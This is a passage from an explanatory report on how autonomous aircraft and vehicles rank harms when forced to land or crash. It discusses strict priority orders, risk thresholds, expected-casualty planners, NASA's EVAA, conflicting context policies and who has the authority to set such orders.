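Software that accepts too little hazard can also run out of time. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, the drone that rejected a clear rooftop because of nonexistent wildlife used up its ten rounds of attempts and had to land anyway.

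Requiring certainty also fails, because the top principle would hardly ever apply. Even at the fair, there is some chance that everybody runs clear in time, so the label would omit people.

### How two acceptable risks become unacceptable

A threshold seems the sensible compromise. The planner might add people to a label only if the chance of injuring someone is at least 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, since it is hard to give a principled reason for choosing 0.1% over 0.2%. A more serious objection is that risks add up.

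Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two skiers on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier. The bystander's moral theory requires shooting a skier who is doing this deliberately but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the theory tolerates a risk of up to 5% of killing an innocent skier, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then acceptable. The chance that at least one skier is innocent is

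1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784, or 7.84%

so shooting both is forbidden. The theory permits each act and prohibits the pair. One reply is to judge each shot separately, but then imagine that a single bullet could stop both skiers. That one act carries a 7.84% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets decides whether it is right.

An aircraft can get into the same position. Suppose it must drop its cargo over a wood to glide as far as a meadow, and the drop and the landing each have an independent 0.08% chance of injuring someone. Each risk is below the 0.1% threshold, but the combined risk is about 0.16%. If the planner returns both actions as one plan, the label includes people, and the agent prefers to land on a power line. If it returns them as separate plans, neither label includes people. Ethan judges each plan by itself, so the outcome depends on how the planner groups the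 actions.

Huemer responds to proposals to limit total risk by considering a whole policy. A court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is far below the threshold will still almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. Similarly, if each forced landing has a 0.08% chance of injuring someone, a fleet that makes 1,000 of them has a 55% chance of injuring at least one person. Keeping that total risk below 0.1% would require a limit of about one in a million per landing, and the limit would have to tighten as the fleet grew.

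Another proposal, from Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. The bystander may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of being wronged. But Huemer shows that this approach can favour endangering a crowd. Suppose landing on a riverbank would expose one angler to a 0.11% risk of injury, while landing at a festival would expose each of 500 people to a 0.09% risk. With a limit of 0.1% per person, the aircraft must avoid the riverbank but may land at the festival, where the expected number of injuries is 0.45 instead of 0.0011.

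Ethan's thresholds are even cruder than those in the philosophers' examples. In Huemer's threshold view, a risk just below the limit still counts, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Ethan leaves such a risk out of the label entirely, so an agent with a 0.1% threshold would accept a 0.09% chance of injuring a person to avoid scratching its own paint.

### Finer principles and finite weights

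A defender of the ordered policy can fix several of these cases by splitting the top principle. The designers could define three bands for the number of people (one, a few, a crowd) and three for the probability of hitting them (remote, possible, likely), replacing one principle with nine. "Likely to hit a crowd" would rank highest, and "remote chance of hitting one person" could rank below "cut off a hospital". The aircraft would then avoid the fair and would not cut off the hospital.

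This is a good repair, and the policy can still be checked because the number of comparisons is finite. The five principles of the low-fuel policy allow 32 different labels per plan, or 1,024 pairs of plans to compare. If each plan falls into at most one of the nine bands, the finer policy allows 160 labels and 25,600 pairs. However, the designers must now decide whether a remote chance of hitting a crowd is worse than a likely collision with one person. This means weighing the number of people at risk against the probability of hitting them, which strict priority was supposed to avoid. The problem of combined risks also recurs at the boundary of every band.

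In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance under risk when combined with additional tools from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the proposal as keeping the strict order but neglecting very small probabilities. That would stop one-in-a-billion dangers from determining every landing. A planner that made only this change would still cut off the hospital to reduce a risk from 100 in a million to 99 in a million, unless both risks were small enough to neglect.

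Huemer would give up strict priority. If certainly violating a principle has a finite weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. In the hospital case, the 1-in-10,000 risk of injury outweighs the blackout only if injuring someone is more than 10,000 times as bad as cutting off the hospital's power.

The ranks alone do not provide such a figure. The doubling weights that reproduce Ethan's order exactly give people 16 and critical infrastructure 8. If the aircraft multiplied those weights by probabilities, it would accept a nearly 50% chance of hitting someone to save a power line it would otherwise certainly hit. The weights put harms in the right order when the outcomes are certain, but they were not meant to measure how much worse one harm is than another. A designer who wants to use probabilities has to make that judgement separately.

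The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theories that keep strict priority for harms that are certain but relax it for unlikely ones, by capping the total weight of the lesser considerations. Suppose all property damage together can never count for more than 100, while injuring a person counts for 1,000. Preventing property damage then never justifies a certain injury, but preventing enough of it can justify up to a 10% risk of one. A 1-in-10,000 risk of injury counts for only 0.1, so the hospital keeps its power. The weakness is that additional damage counts for very little near the limit. If the damage already counts for 99, blacking out a second hospital can add at most 1.

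### The value of an order people can read

None of these arguments shows that an aircraft should calculate expected harm during an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines what an agent ought to do, from a decision procedure, the method the agent uses to choose. A strict order could be wrong as a moral theory and still be a useful procedure for an agent with poor information and little time.

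Strict priority has two practical advantages. A pilot, a regulator or someone who lives under the flight path can read five ranked principles and object to one of them, which is much harder with a table of decimal weights. The order also doesn't require exact probabilities. The vision systems described earlier often cannot quantify their uncertainty. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can reverse a calculation of expected harm, but the error changes a yes-or-no label only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

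A written explanation is a weaker substitute. The language-model system of Hua and colleagues can take account of a football match near a landing site and justify its assessment in ordinary language. This helps an investigator after a landing, but a regulator can't use it to predict what the system will do next time.

The case for a readable order of principles is strongest when its ranks match what people care about. The examples of the walker and the fair show that the 2013 policy is too coarse for that. Designers would have to add some of the finer principles, but if the list grows too long, it will be no easier to read than a formula.

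### EVAA and its Moral Compass

Engineers at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center took a numerical approach. Their Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is based on a safety system for the F-16 fighter. If the pilot is about to hit the ground, the F-16 system takes control at the last possible moment, flies clear and gives control back. NASA credits the F-16 system with saving 11 pilots.

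EVAA extends the idea to other dangers and to aircraft without pilots. It uses a separate monitor for each danger, such as the ground, other aircraft or a no-fly zone. The project's principal investigator, Mark Skoog, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single program covering every danger would be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to supervise.

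Separate monitors can disagree. One may want to turn left to avoid an aircraft while another wants to turn right to avoid a hill. EVAA settles the matter in three steps:

1. Each monitor estimates what will happen if it does not get control.
2. It uses a set of "rules of behaviour" to turn that outcome into a consequence score.
3. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest score.

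Skoog compared this to a driver who has to choose between hitting a cat and going off a cliff. The weights come from whichever rules the aircraft has loaded, not from the architecture.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the intended order of priority as human safety, then property, then the mission. In the slides for *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog counts a midair collision as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. An unmanned aircraft may therefore have to fly into a hillside to avoid hitting a piloted aircraft.

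Whether this amounts to strict priority depends on whether the scores account for probability. Suppose a fatal collision scores 90 and the loss of the aircraft scores 40. If the scores are fixed, preventing a fatal collision always takes priority, however unlikely the collision is. If each monitor multiplies its score by the probability of the outcome, a 1% chance of a fatal collision scores only 0.9, while the certain loss of the aircraft still scores 40. With these invented scores, the aircraft would accept up to a 44% chance of a fatal collision to save itself, even though a fatal collision has the higher base score. NASA describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety", which suggests that probability plays a part.

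Selecting the highest score also involves a judgement not to add up harms. A single monitor that scores 90 overrides three that each score 80, even if following it makes the harms that the other three are meant to prevent certain. EVAA may have a partial safeguard against this. The second-phase diagram in Skoog's slides includes a manoeuvre selector and a category of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", so a monitor without control may still be able to rule out some turns.

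The team tested in flight the conflict between monitors. Tests of the first version began in May 2017, and Skoog's slides show control passing between waypoint following, a no-fly-zone monitor and ground collision avoidance near a 600-foot obstacle. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* lists a forced landing system among the functions developed between 2015 and 2017.

The second version was due to fly on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone weighing about 120 pounds (54 kg), but the pandemic kept the team from completing those flights, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. NASA reports that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. In rural and wilderness areas, its forced landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot flying by line of sight, and the team inspected many of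 the results in the field. These results are encouraging for finding a safe place to land, but they are weaker evidence about choosing between people and infrastructure, since open country offers more sites that endanger neither.

### Counting expected casualties

Other planners estimate how much harm each landing would cause. Their basic measure is the expected number of casualties, which is the sum of each exposed person's chance of injury. If everyone at a site has a 1% chance of injury, landing near the one walker gives 0.01 expected casualties and landing at the fair gives 3. These planners would land the aircraft near the walker, whether or not there is a greenhouse.

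Di Donato and Atkins (2017), in *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning*, rate a site on the landing area itself and on the risks to people, property and the aircraft, with a separate weight for each. They pay particular attention to how the number of people changes over time, since a district full of bars, for example, is busier on a Friday night than on a Monday morning. To estimate these changes, they combined census figures with records of calls and texts from the Milan area in November and December 2013.

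This replaces a yes-or-no label with an estimate of how many people are present, something Ethan does not have. Using phone activity for the estimate also raises a moral problem, because young children without phones are not counted, and a playground could look emptier than an office car park with the same number of people. The census figures may correct some of that, but they show where people live rather than where they are during the day.

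The weights also set an exchange rate between people and property. Suppose a planner values both in money and must choose between a 1-in-10,000 chance of a casualty and certain damage of £500,000 to a building. The planner protects the building unless it values a casualty at more than £5 billion. If the damage is instead £50 to a fence, the threshold is £500,000. A planner that values a casualty at £5 million would therefore sacrifice the fence and protect the building. Many people would accept both results, but fewer would be comfortable writing down the £5 million. When the value is implied by a weight of 0.7 on an abstract risk scale, it is easy to miss that somebody has chosen it.

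Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, flight-tested software that predicts where a failing drone would fall. The software estimates the probability of a casualty there from the population density, how many people are sheltered indoors, the size of the impact area and the energy of the impact. It sorts this probability into four levels of severity and the chance of losing control into four levels of likelihood. It then looks up the combination in a table to decide whether the drone should carry on, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately.

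In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software only recorded its recommendations. In another 54, up to October 2023, it could send commands to the autopilot. The drone flew over an empty range at NASA's Langley Research Center, with virtual buildings and crowds. The team raised the software's estimate of the chance of losing control by giving it a strong wind as input, rather than by impairing the motors or autopilot, which could have damaged the drone. Ancel and colleagues say these virtual elements gave good verification results but not full validation.

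In one flight, the drone was passing between two virtual buildings, over a dense virtual crowd. One monitor triggered a recommendation to hover because of the buildings, and the casualty estimate triggered one to land immediately. Landing had the higher fixed priority in the table, so the software started a descent, and the pilot took over within seconds. That order reflects a value judgement that coming down under control is better than flying on and perhaps falling. This may be right, but the software did not compare the people directly below with those further along the route.

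The software uses population density only when responding to a possible loss of control. If the battery has less than 200 seconds of flight left, it recommends an immediate landing regardless of who is below. A system with a detailed casualty model can therefore contain a fixed rule that ignores casualties, and a reader has to check the whole program to find it.

Newer planners also account for risk to people in other aircraft. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) plans routes for a Cessna 182 that has lost its engine near Washington, D.C. It measures ground risk by the population density under the route, and airspace risk by the time spent in or near busy flight corridors and no-fly zones. The traffic data come from 29 January 2025, up to the minute when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided there. With only airspace risk included, the planner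 took an average of 2.9 seconds per route on a laptop.

Reducing both risks at once requires a judgement about how many seconds over a crowded neighbourhood are as bad as one second in an approach path. The search also adds up airspace exposure along the whole route, but estimates ground risk for each next step and gives it less weight at higher altitudes. These choices help the search find a route quickly, but they also affect who is put at risk.

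*Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) treats the risk of fatalities and the risk to property as separate objectives for ordinary drone flights, rather than combining them into a single total. Planners of this kind typically return a set of routes, each better on one objective and worse on another, so that people can see the trade-off before choosing. This is useful when flights are planned in advance. During a forced landing, there may be nobody to choose, so the aircraft needs a rule for picking one route from the set, which an ordered policy could provide.

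The expected number of casualties also doesn't show how the risk is shared. A planner that minimises this number will keep sending failing aircraft towards the same thinly populated places. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A farmer who lives beneath a busy delivery route but never receives a parcel could reasonably object, even if this arrangement produces the fewest casualties.

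## When the order has gaps or two orders clash

An Ethan policy always ranks any two harms, though it may rank them badly. In the 2013 design, the aircraft is in only one known context at a time, so the designers can write one list that covers every pair of principles. If two contexts apply at once, there are two lists, and some pairs of principles may appear on neither.

### Ties and gaps

The principles are compared by the relation "at least as grave to violate as". This relation is a preorder if every principle is at least as grave as itself and if, whenever A is at least as grave as B and B is at least as grave as C, A is also at least as grave as C. That leaves four possibilities for any two principles.

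| Is A at least as grave as B? | Is B at least as grave as A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is graver |
| No | Yes | B is graver |
| Yes | Yes | Tie: they are equally grave |
| No | No | Gap: there is no verdict |

A total order, such as an Ethan policy, allows ties but rules out the last row. Two principles in the last row are incomparable.

Ties and gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a way to tell them apart, the Small Improvement Argument. In Joseph Raz's example, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two were not equally good.

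The same test works for harms. Suppose a designer cannot say whether it is worse to hit a power line or a herd of cattle. Now suppose that hitting the power line would also break a fence. If that makes the power line clearly worse, the two harms were tied. If the designer still cannot say which is worse, the order has a gap.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think that one option is better and people don't know which. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, or that the options are "on a par", Ruth Chang's term for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. This matters to designers because further study can close a gap that comes from ignorance, but may not close the others.

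### A landing in two contexts

Dennis and colleagues give an abstract example of a gap. Principle A ranks below B in one context and below C in an overlapping context, but B and C are not ranked against each other. An agent in both contexts cannot judge whether a plan that violates B is more ethical than one that violates C.

Their own policies fit this pattern. Suppose an aircraft low on fuel is gliding towards the edge of an airport, where the policy for the brake failure also applies. The low-fuel policy ranks damage to the aircraft below damage to critical infrastructure, and the airport policy ranks it below damage to airport hardware. Leaving out the 500-foot rule, which every landing would break, the aircraft can reach three places:

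- a pond, where it would wreck only itself
- a grass strip outside the fence, where it would hit a power line
- the end of the runway, where it would hit the lights

The pond is better than the strip under one policy and better than the runway under the other. If the aircraft can't reach the pond, neither policy compares the strip with the runway. A person might class runway lights as objects on the ground, which the low-fuel policy does rank, but the program doesn't store that link.

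A program that compared the stored numbers would miss the gap. Infrastructure has rank 4 and airport hardware has rank 2, so the aircraft would head for the runway, even though the numbers come from separate lists. People have rank 3 in the airport policy, so the same method would make hitting a power line worse than hitting a member of the airport staff. In the abstract example, B and C both have rank 2, so the gap would look like a tie. The plan order has the same weakness, because two plans count as equally ethical whenever neither is more ethical.

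If "aircraft" in the intruder policy means the same as "manned aircraft" in the brake-failure policy, the three published policies contain eight principles, which make 28 pairs. Combining the policies' rankings settles the order of 24 pairs and leaves only four gaps. For example, one policy ranks infrastructure below people and another ranks people below manned aircraft, so infrastructure ranks below manned aircraft. The gaps are between airport hardware and each of infrastructure, objects on the ground, the 500-foot rule and the turn-right rule.

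### Opposite rankings

Chaining fails when two contexts rank the same pair in opposite orders. The published policies contain no such clash. In an invented example, a policy for farmland ranks damage to a power line as worse than harm to animals, and a policy for nature reserves ranks them the other way round. An aircraft has to land on a farm inside a reserve, where it can reach either a field with a power line or a field with ponies.

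If the designers merge the two policies into one preorder, each harm becomes at least as grave as the other, so the two tie. A minor harm such as a broken fence could then decide the choice, although neither policy treats the two harms as equal. If the designers keep only the rankings that both policies share, the clash becomes a gap, which describes the disagreement better. They could also fall back on the formal principles, which put animals above property, but whoever wrote the farmland policy presumably had a reason to depart from that order.

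Contexts can clash without overlapping. Suppose the farm and the reserve only share a border, with the power line on the farm and the ponies in the reserve. An agent that chooses again whenever its context changes will first head for the ponies, cross the border, and turn back towards the power line. Ethan's rule against reusing plans would end this after one reversal, but the aircraft would already have wasted height. Judging each site by its local policy doesn't help, because each site involves the harm that its local policy ranks as worse.

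### Context agents

Dennis and colleagues proposed a "context agent" for contexts that nobody foresaw. This program represents the place or situation the aircraft is entering. The aircraft sends it the formal principles, and the context agent returns the outcomes that would violate each one there. At a bird sanctuary, it might list flying low over the nests under "do not harm animals". As with the planner, the aircraft does not share its ranking and makes the choice itself. Both programs must interpret the formal principles in the same way.

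Because the reply contains no ranks, two context agents cannot give the aircraft opposite orders of priority. But the aircraft then has only its formal order, so it would protect itself ahead of any other property. A landowner who ran the local context agent would also have a reason to list as many harms as possible, so that aircraft would come down on someone else's land.

Some places will have no context agent. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) identifies context and uncertainty as the two main difficulties for verification. It notes that in the worst case, both the designer and the system have only a minimal representation of the environment, but people still hope for the correct decision.

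### Juno

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, pointed out that the Ethan work included no account of how an outside agent would supply a ranking for each context. Their system, Juno, is a BDI agent that contains an ethical reasoner and stores the differences between contexts itself. They tried it on a smart home.

Each context in Juno has a guard, which is a logical condition such as "it is night", and an update, which lists changes to a default model. In the default model, for example, being able to see is worth 10 and using electricity is worth −1. The night update lowers the value of seeing to 0. In every cycle, Juno takes in new information, returns to the default model, applies each update whose guard holds, works out which actions are permissible, and selects one.

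Several guards, such as "night" and "fire", can hold at once. Juno therefore requires that if two guards can hold together, their updates agree on every value they both set. This prevents clashes instead of resolving them. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to further work.

Applied to the aircraft, the requirement would expose the clash on the farm inside the reserve before any flight, but not the clash at the shared border, where the two guards never hold at the same time. It would also leave the gap at the airport undetected. There, infrastructure and hardware would each get a number from a different context without contradiction, and the reasoner would compare the numbers as if they were on the same scale.

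Model checking can find some of what this requirement misses. The researchers checked the smart home over all combinations and sequences of contexts and proved

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

where ◇ means "eventually" and D means that the agent attempts the action. The property held for a reasoner that maximises utility and for one based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means. A similar check on the aircraft could ask whether it ever turns back towards a site that it gave up while the site was still usable. That would reveal the problem at the border.

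### Rulebooks that leave several options

The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues allow gaps in the order, on the maxim that "good specifications specify little". In their example of a car with an obstacle ahead, the rules against leaving the lane and against passing too close to the obstacle are unranked relative to each other. Of the car's four routes, a ends behind the obstacle, b squeezes past it within the lane, and c and d leave the lane. Routes b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. Both b and c remain because each breaks a different one of the two unranked rules.

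*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) calls an option optimal if no other option is strictly better, so a rulebook can have several optimal options. A rulebook cannot produce a cycle in which every option is worse than another. The paper gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as one example of incomparable rules, whereas Ethan's formal order places them two ranks apart.

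At the airport, a rulebook would select the pond if the aircraft could reach it. Otherwise, both the strip and the runway would remain options. They would both remain even if landing on the strip would also wreck the aircraft, as the test for a gap requires.

A tie between two rules has the same effect. If infrastructure and airport hardware had equal rank, a rulebook would still not rank the strip against the runway, because it treats two outcomes as equivalent only if they violate every rule to the same degree. Developers can solve this by combining the tied rules into one, for instance by adding up weighted violations. Ethan's method of counting violations at each rank does this with every weight set to 1.

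In practice, engineers add the missing priorities before the car drives. At nuTonomy, developers added them until the order was total. The company's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups. Penlington and colleagues define a rulebook as totally ordered.

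Developers can fill the gaps in any rulebook by extending it to a total order. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on the result that this can always be done without contradicting the original order, and that the best option under the extended order is also optimal under the original. But one extension sends the aircraft into the power line and another sends it into the runway lights, so whoever extends the order makes the choice that the original left open.

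### The drone dilemma

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) designed a dilemma in which the harms are hard to compare. A military drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it arrives, a missile is launched at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. It can instead destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

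The model contains four facts, each with two values: the civilians are safe or harmed, the drone is intact or destroyed, the launcher is destroyed or not, and the factory is safe or threatened. Each decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The researchers classify each resulting fact as positive or negative and assign it to a field, either humans or goods. They then use three ethical frameworks to judge both decisions.

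| Framework | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, fields not ranked | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, humans above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Either, depending on the test of proportionality |

Under the utilitarian model, one decision is preferable to another only if both its good and its bad results compare favourably. If the fields are unranked, harmed civilians cannot be compared with a threatened factory, so the model gives no verdict. Ranking humans above goods produces a verdict, but this is again strict priority, and Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the size of the harms.

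The deontological model evaluates only the nature of each decision, and the researchers assumed both decisions were good. The double-effect model rules out blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. The researchers question this result, asking whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

Whether destroying the launcher is permissible depends on how the model matches bad results with good ones. If each bad result needs only one good result to justify it, the safety of the factory justifies the harm to the civilians. If every good result must be important enough to justify some bad one, destroying the launcher is impermissible, because keeping the drone intact does not justify harming people.

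Ranking the fields fills only the gaps between fields. A power line and runway lights are both goods, so the result for the aircraft at the airport would still be "undetermined" unless someone also ranked goods against one another. The factory also counts as goods, although people presumably work there, and counting them would put humans on both sides of the dilemma.

Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework is not enough and mention voting as a possible way to combine several. Voting would not remove the need for an order. Suppose each "acceptable" counts as one vote. If humans are ranked above goods, blocking the missile gets two votes and destroying the launcher gets one or two, depending on the test of proportionality. If humans and goods are unranked, blocking the missile gets one vote and destroying the launcher again gets one or two. The drone could therefore block the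 missile, destroy the launcher or face a tie, depending on the ranking and the proportionality test its designers chose beforehand.

### Choosing without a verdict

In this model, doing nothing is a decision with consequences like any other. For a gliding aircraft, those consequences come quickly. If it travels 10 metres forward for every metre of height it loses and sinks at 3 metres per second, each 10 seconds of indecision shortens its range by 300 metres. Juno does nothing when its reasoner permits no action. That may be tolerable in a house, but in an aircraft it has the same drawback as a veto.

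The aircraft can still use the part of the order it has. It should discard every site that is worse than another, so even if the order doesn't rank the power line against the runway lights, the aircraft has no reason to consider a field with people. It can then choose between the remaining sites on practical criteria, such as which one it is more certain to reach. Early in the descent, it may be able to keep both within range while a remote pilot decides. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine sharing authority with an operator could present possible decisions with arguments for and against each. If the pilot hasn't answered by a set height, the aircraft has to commit to a site.

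For a single choice, this treats a gap much like a tie. The difference matters when the aircraft chooses repeatedly. Suppose it is heading for the strip, finds that the order doesn't rank the strip against the runway, and switches to the runway. It then finds a second strip, where it would hit a power line and also wreck itself. The order doesn't rank that strip against the runway either, so the aircraft switches again. Neither switch took it to a site ranked below the one it was leaving, yet the second strip is plainly worse than the first.

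Designers can prevent this with a rule that, once the aircraft has chosen a site, it changes course only if it finds a better one or the chosen site becomes unusable. They can state that rule as a property and model-check it before the flight.

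## Who sets the order

An Ethan agent applies its order of principles but does not choose it. Dennis and colleagues proposed the prototype's order as an example. They credit their two advisers, a retired navigator and a private pilot, only with the emergency scenarios. An example order is enough for a prototype, but the order for an aircraft that flies over the public needs to be set by somebody entitled to do so.

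### Expertise, responsibility and authority

Pilots and navigators know what can go wrong in flight and which manoeuvres are still possible when it does. That knowledge isn't enough to decide whether wrecking a power line is worse than killing a herd of cattle. The answer determines which losses other people will bear, and a pilot's licence doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision for them.

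Dennis and Fisher assign responsibility for the outcome to the developer or deployer, but that responsibility does not include the authority to set the order, just as a builder is answerable for a house that collapses but does not write the building code. That authority belongs to a person or body whose decision the people at risk have reason to accept, even if they would have ranked the harms differently.

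Wongpiromsarn suggests, as future work, that software could learn rules and their priorities from expert demonstrations. For an aircraft, the experts' habits would then become the policy, even if nobody intended to give the experts that authority. Some pilots stretch a glide to save the aeroplane, so an order learned from them might rank saving the aircraft too high.

### What aviation law already requires

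Regulators have the strongest claim to authority, since they act under laws that bind everyone and already decide which aircraft may fly. They also set rules that affect forced landings. Section 91.119 of the US aviation regulations requires pilots to fly high enough that, if an engine fails, they can land without undue hazard to people or property on the surface. Section 107.19 requires the remote pilot of a small drone to ensure that it poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control.

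Both provisions name people and property together without ranking them. The drone rule does imply that other property takes priority over the drone, because the phrase "other property" excludes the drone. This supports the low-fuel policy, which ranks protecting the aircraft last, and counts against the formal order, which ranks it above protecting other people's property. Neither provision mentions animals, so a farmer's cattle are covered only as property and wild deer are not covered.

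The emergency powers described at the start of this report add another priority, safety over the ordinary rules. The intruder policy follows it by treating a breach of the turn-right rule as less serious than any collision. The low-fuel policy does not follow it completely, because it ranks breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2) as worse than damaging the aircraft (rank 1). An agent with that policy would wreck the aircraft rather than pass 400 feet from a parked car. A pilot in the same emergency would probably be allowed to fly that close.

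The law therefore sets only parts of an order. It doesn't specify which a developer should choose when the aircraft must hit the power line, the greenhouse or the cattle.

### The German code for automated driving

Germany has gone further, but for cars rather than aircraft. In September 2016, its transport ministry set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017), the members included legal scholars, scientists, and representatives of industry and the churches. The commission's report (2017) contained 20 guidelines.

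Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars* describes the guideline closest to an Ethan policy. That guideline requires the car's software, in a conflict, to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents personal injury. It matches the top of Ethan's formal order but leaves the rest open, because it does not rank animals against property or the vehicle against other people's belongings.

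The guideline also shares a weakness with Ethan's top principle, since even a bruise counts as "personal injury". A commission of eminent people can settle who has authority over an order but still leave the order too imprecise for a machine.

Another guideline, summarised by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Ethan's published principles comply, since they refer only to "people". A designer who ranked hitting children as worse than hitting adults would break the guideline. The aircraft could still avoid a school because many people are likely to be there.

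The guidelines were recommendations when the commission published them. Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported two months later that the ministry would implement and enforce them. In 2021, Germany wrote the central ideas into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. If an autonomous vehicle cannot avoid all harm, its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

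So a legislature can enact an order of harms, at least a short one. The commission also had a mixed membership and published its reasons, which helped the public debate the order before it became law. But the process was slow. Almost five years passed between the commission's first work and the statute, even though the order had only two priorities and most people already agreed on them.

### European and American rules in preparation

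The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, but they don't address who orders the ethical principles. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA opened to public comment for three months. The proposal contains technical guidance on "AI trustworthiness", in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation.

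EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of slides from November 2025, lists some of the ethical objectives for Level 2 systems, in which a human and an AI work as a team. The system must not create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour, manipulate its user or have "socially unacceptable characteristics". An aircraft that picks a landing site with no human involved is above Level 2.

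The last objective could still be a useful model because it rules out bad orders. An order that steered failing aircraft towards poorer districts, for example, would surely be socially unacceptable. But many different orders would be acceptable, including some that rank protecting cattle above protecting power lines and some that do the reverse.

In the United States, the FAA's August 2025 draft rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, still under review, would restrict flights over people according to the population density below. Such limits reduce the number of people a failing drone can endanger. They do not determine which of two sites the drone should choose when it has to come down, so an operator could comply with them and still need another source for the order of principles.

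### Asking stakeholders and the public

Some researchers in machine ethics would have stakeholders set the order. Dennis and Fisher describe an approach in which developers ask the people concerned about their values and priorities, write these into the program, and have the same people approve the result. The program is then supposed to be correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher give the smart home that would not evacuate as a counterexample, because people can approve rules without seeing what follows from them.

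Unmanned aircraft also make it harder to decide who counts as a stakeholder. A delivery company can easily consult its customers, its insurer and the shops it serves, all of whom gain from the flights. The people under the route change by the hour, may never order anything, and bear most of the risk on the ground. Approval from the company's customers and partners gives it no authority to rank harms to the people below.

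A local council or residents' association could speak for people under the route. Its members would probably judge specific cases better than rankings. They may find nothing wrong with the order "people, then infrastructure, then objects" until they are asked whether the aircraft should land in a fair with 300 visitors to spare a greenhouse. If they reject the landing, the developers know that their principles are too coarse, regardless of what residents thought of the list.

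EASA surveyed opinion on AI in 2024/2025, but among people who work in aviation. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the results. Respondents' average acceptance of the AI uses described to them was 4.4 out of 7, according to Aerospace Testing International, and around two-thirds rejected at least one. Their main concerns were privacy, accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance. They also worried that human skills would decline. A large majority wanted strong regulation and supervision by EASA and the national authorities.

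That majority is weak evidence that professionals would accept an order of principles set by a regulator, because supervising a system is different from ranking harms for it, and the reported results concern acceptance of AI in general. EASA plans further public consultations, where it could put the question to people outside the industry.

The best-known attempt to ask the public was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose whom it should spare. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

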